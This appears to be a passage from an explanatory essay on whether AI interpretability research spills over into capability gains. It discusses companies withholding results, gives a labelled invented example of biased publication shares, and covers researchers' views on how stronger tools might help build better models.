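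Unpublished research makes the public evidence even less reliable. Tan (2026) guesses, from outside the AI companies, that they hold alignment research they can never publish because it is too close to their capability secrets, for example in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic has said that it treats no research area as automatically safe to publish and weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities. A company that follows such a policy carefully will hold back the results that would count as spillover.

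An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a company's interpretability researchers produce 100 results, five of which improve capabilities. If the company publishes one of those five and 80 of the other 95, outsiders see one capability result among 81, or 1.2%, when the true share is 5%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figures, and the number of capability results withheld could as easily be zero.

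The past may also be a bad guide to what stronger tools will do. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities would grow roughly in proportion to its usefulness for alignment, so the lack of spillover up to 2023 might only have meant that the tools were too weak for either purpose. One researcher they consulted thought that proper alignment would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that was roughly as good as GPT-2. Anyone with that understanding would probably also see how to build much better models than those produced by trial and error.

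The sceptic in the thread about the rocket analogy also expected interpretability to become useful for capabilities as it improved, but was unsure whether it would ever be more effective than working on capabilities directly. Few people had tried to use it this way by 2025, when Ho guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers.
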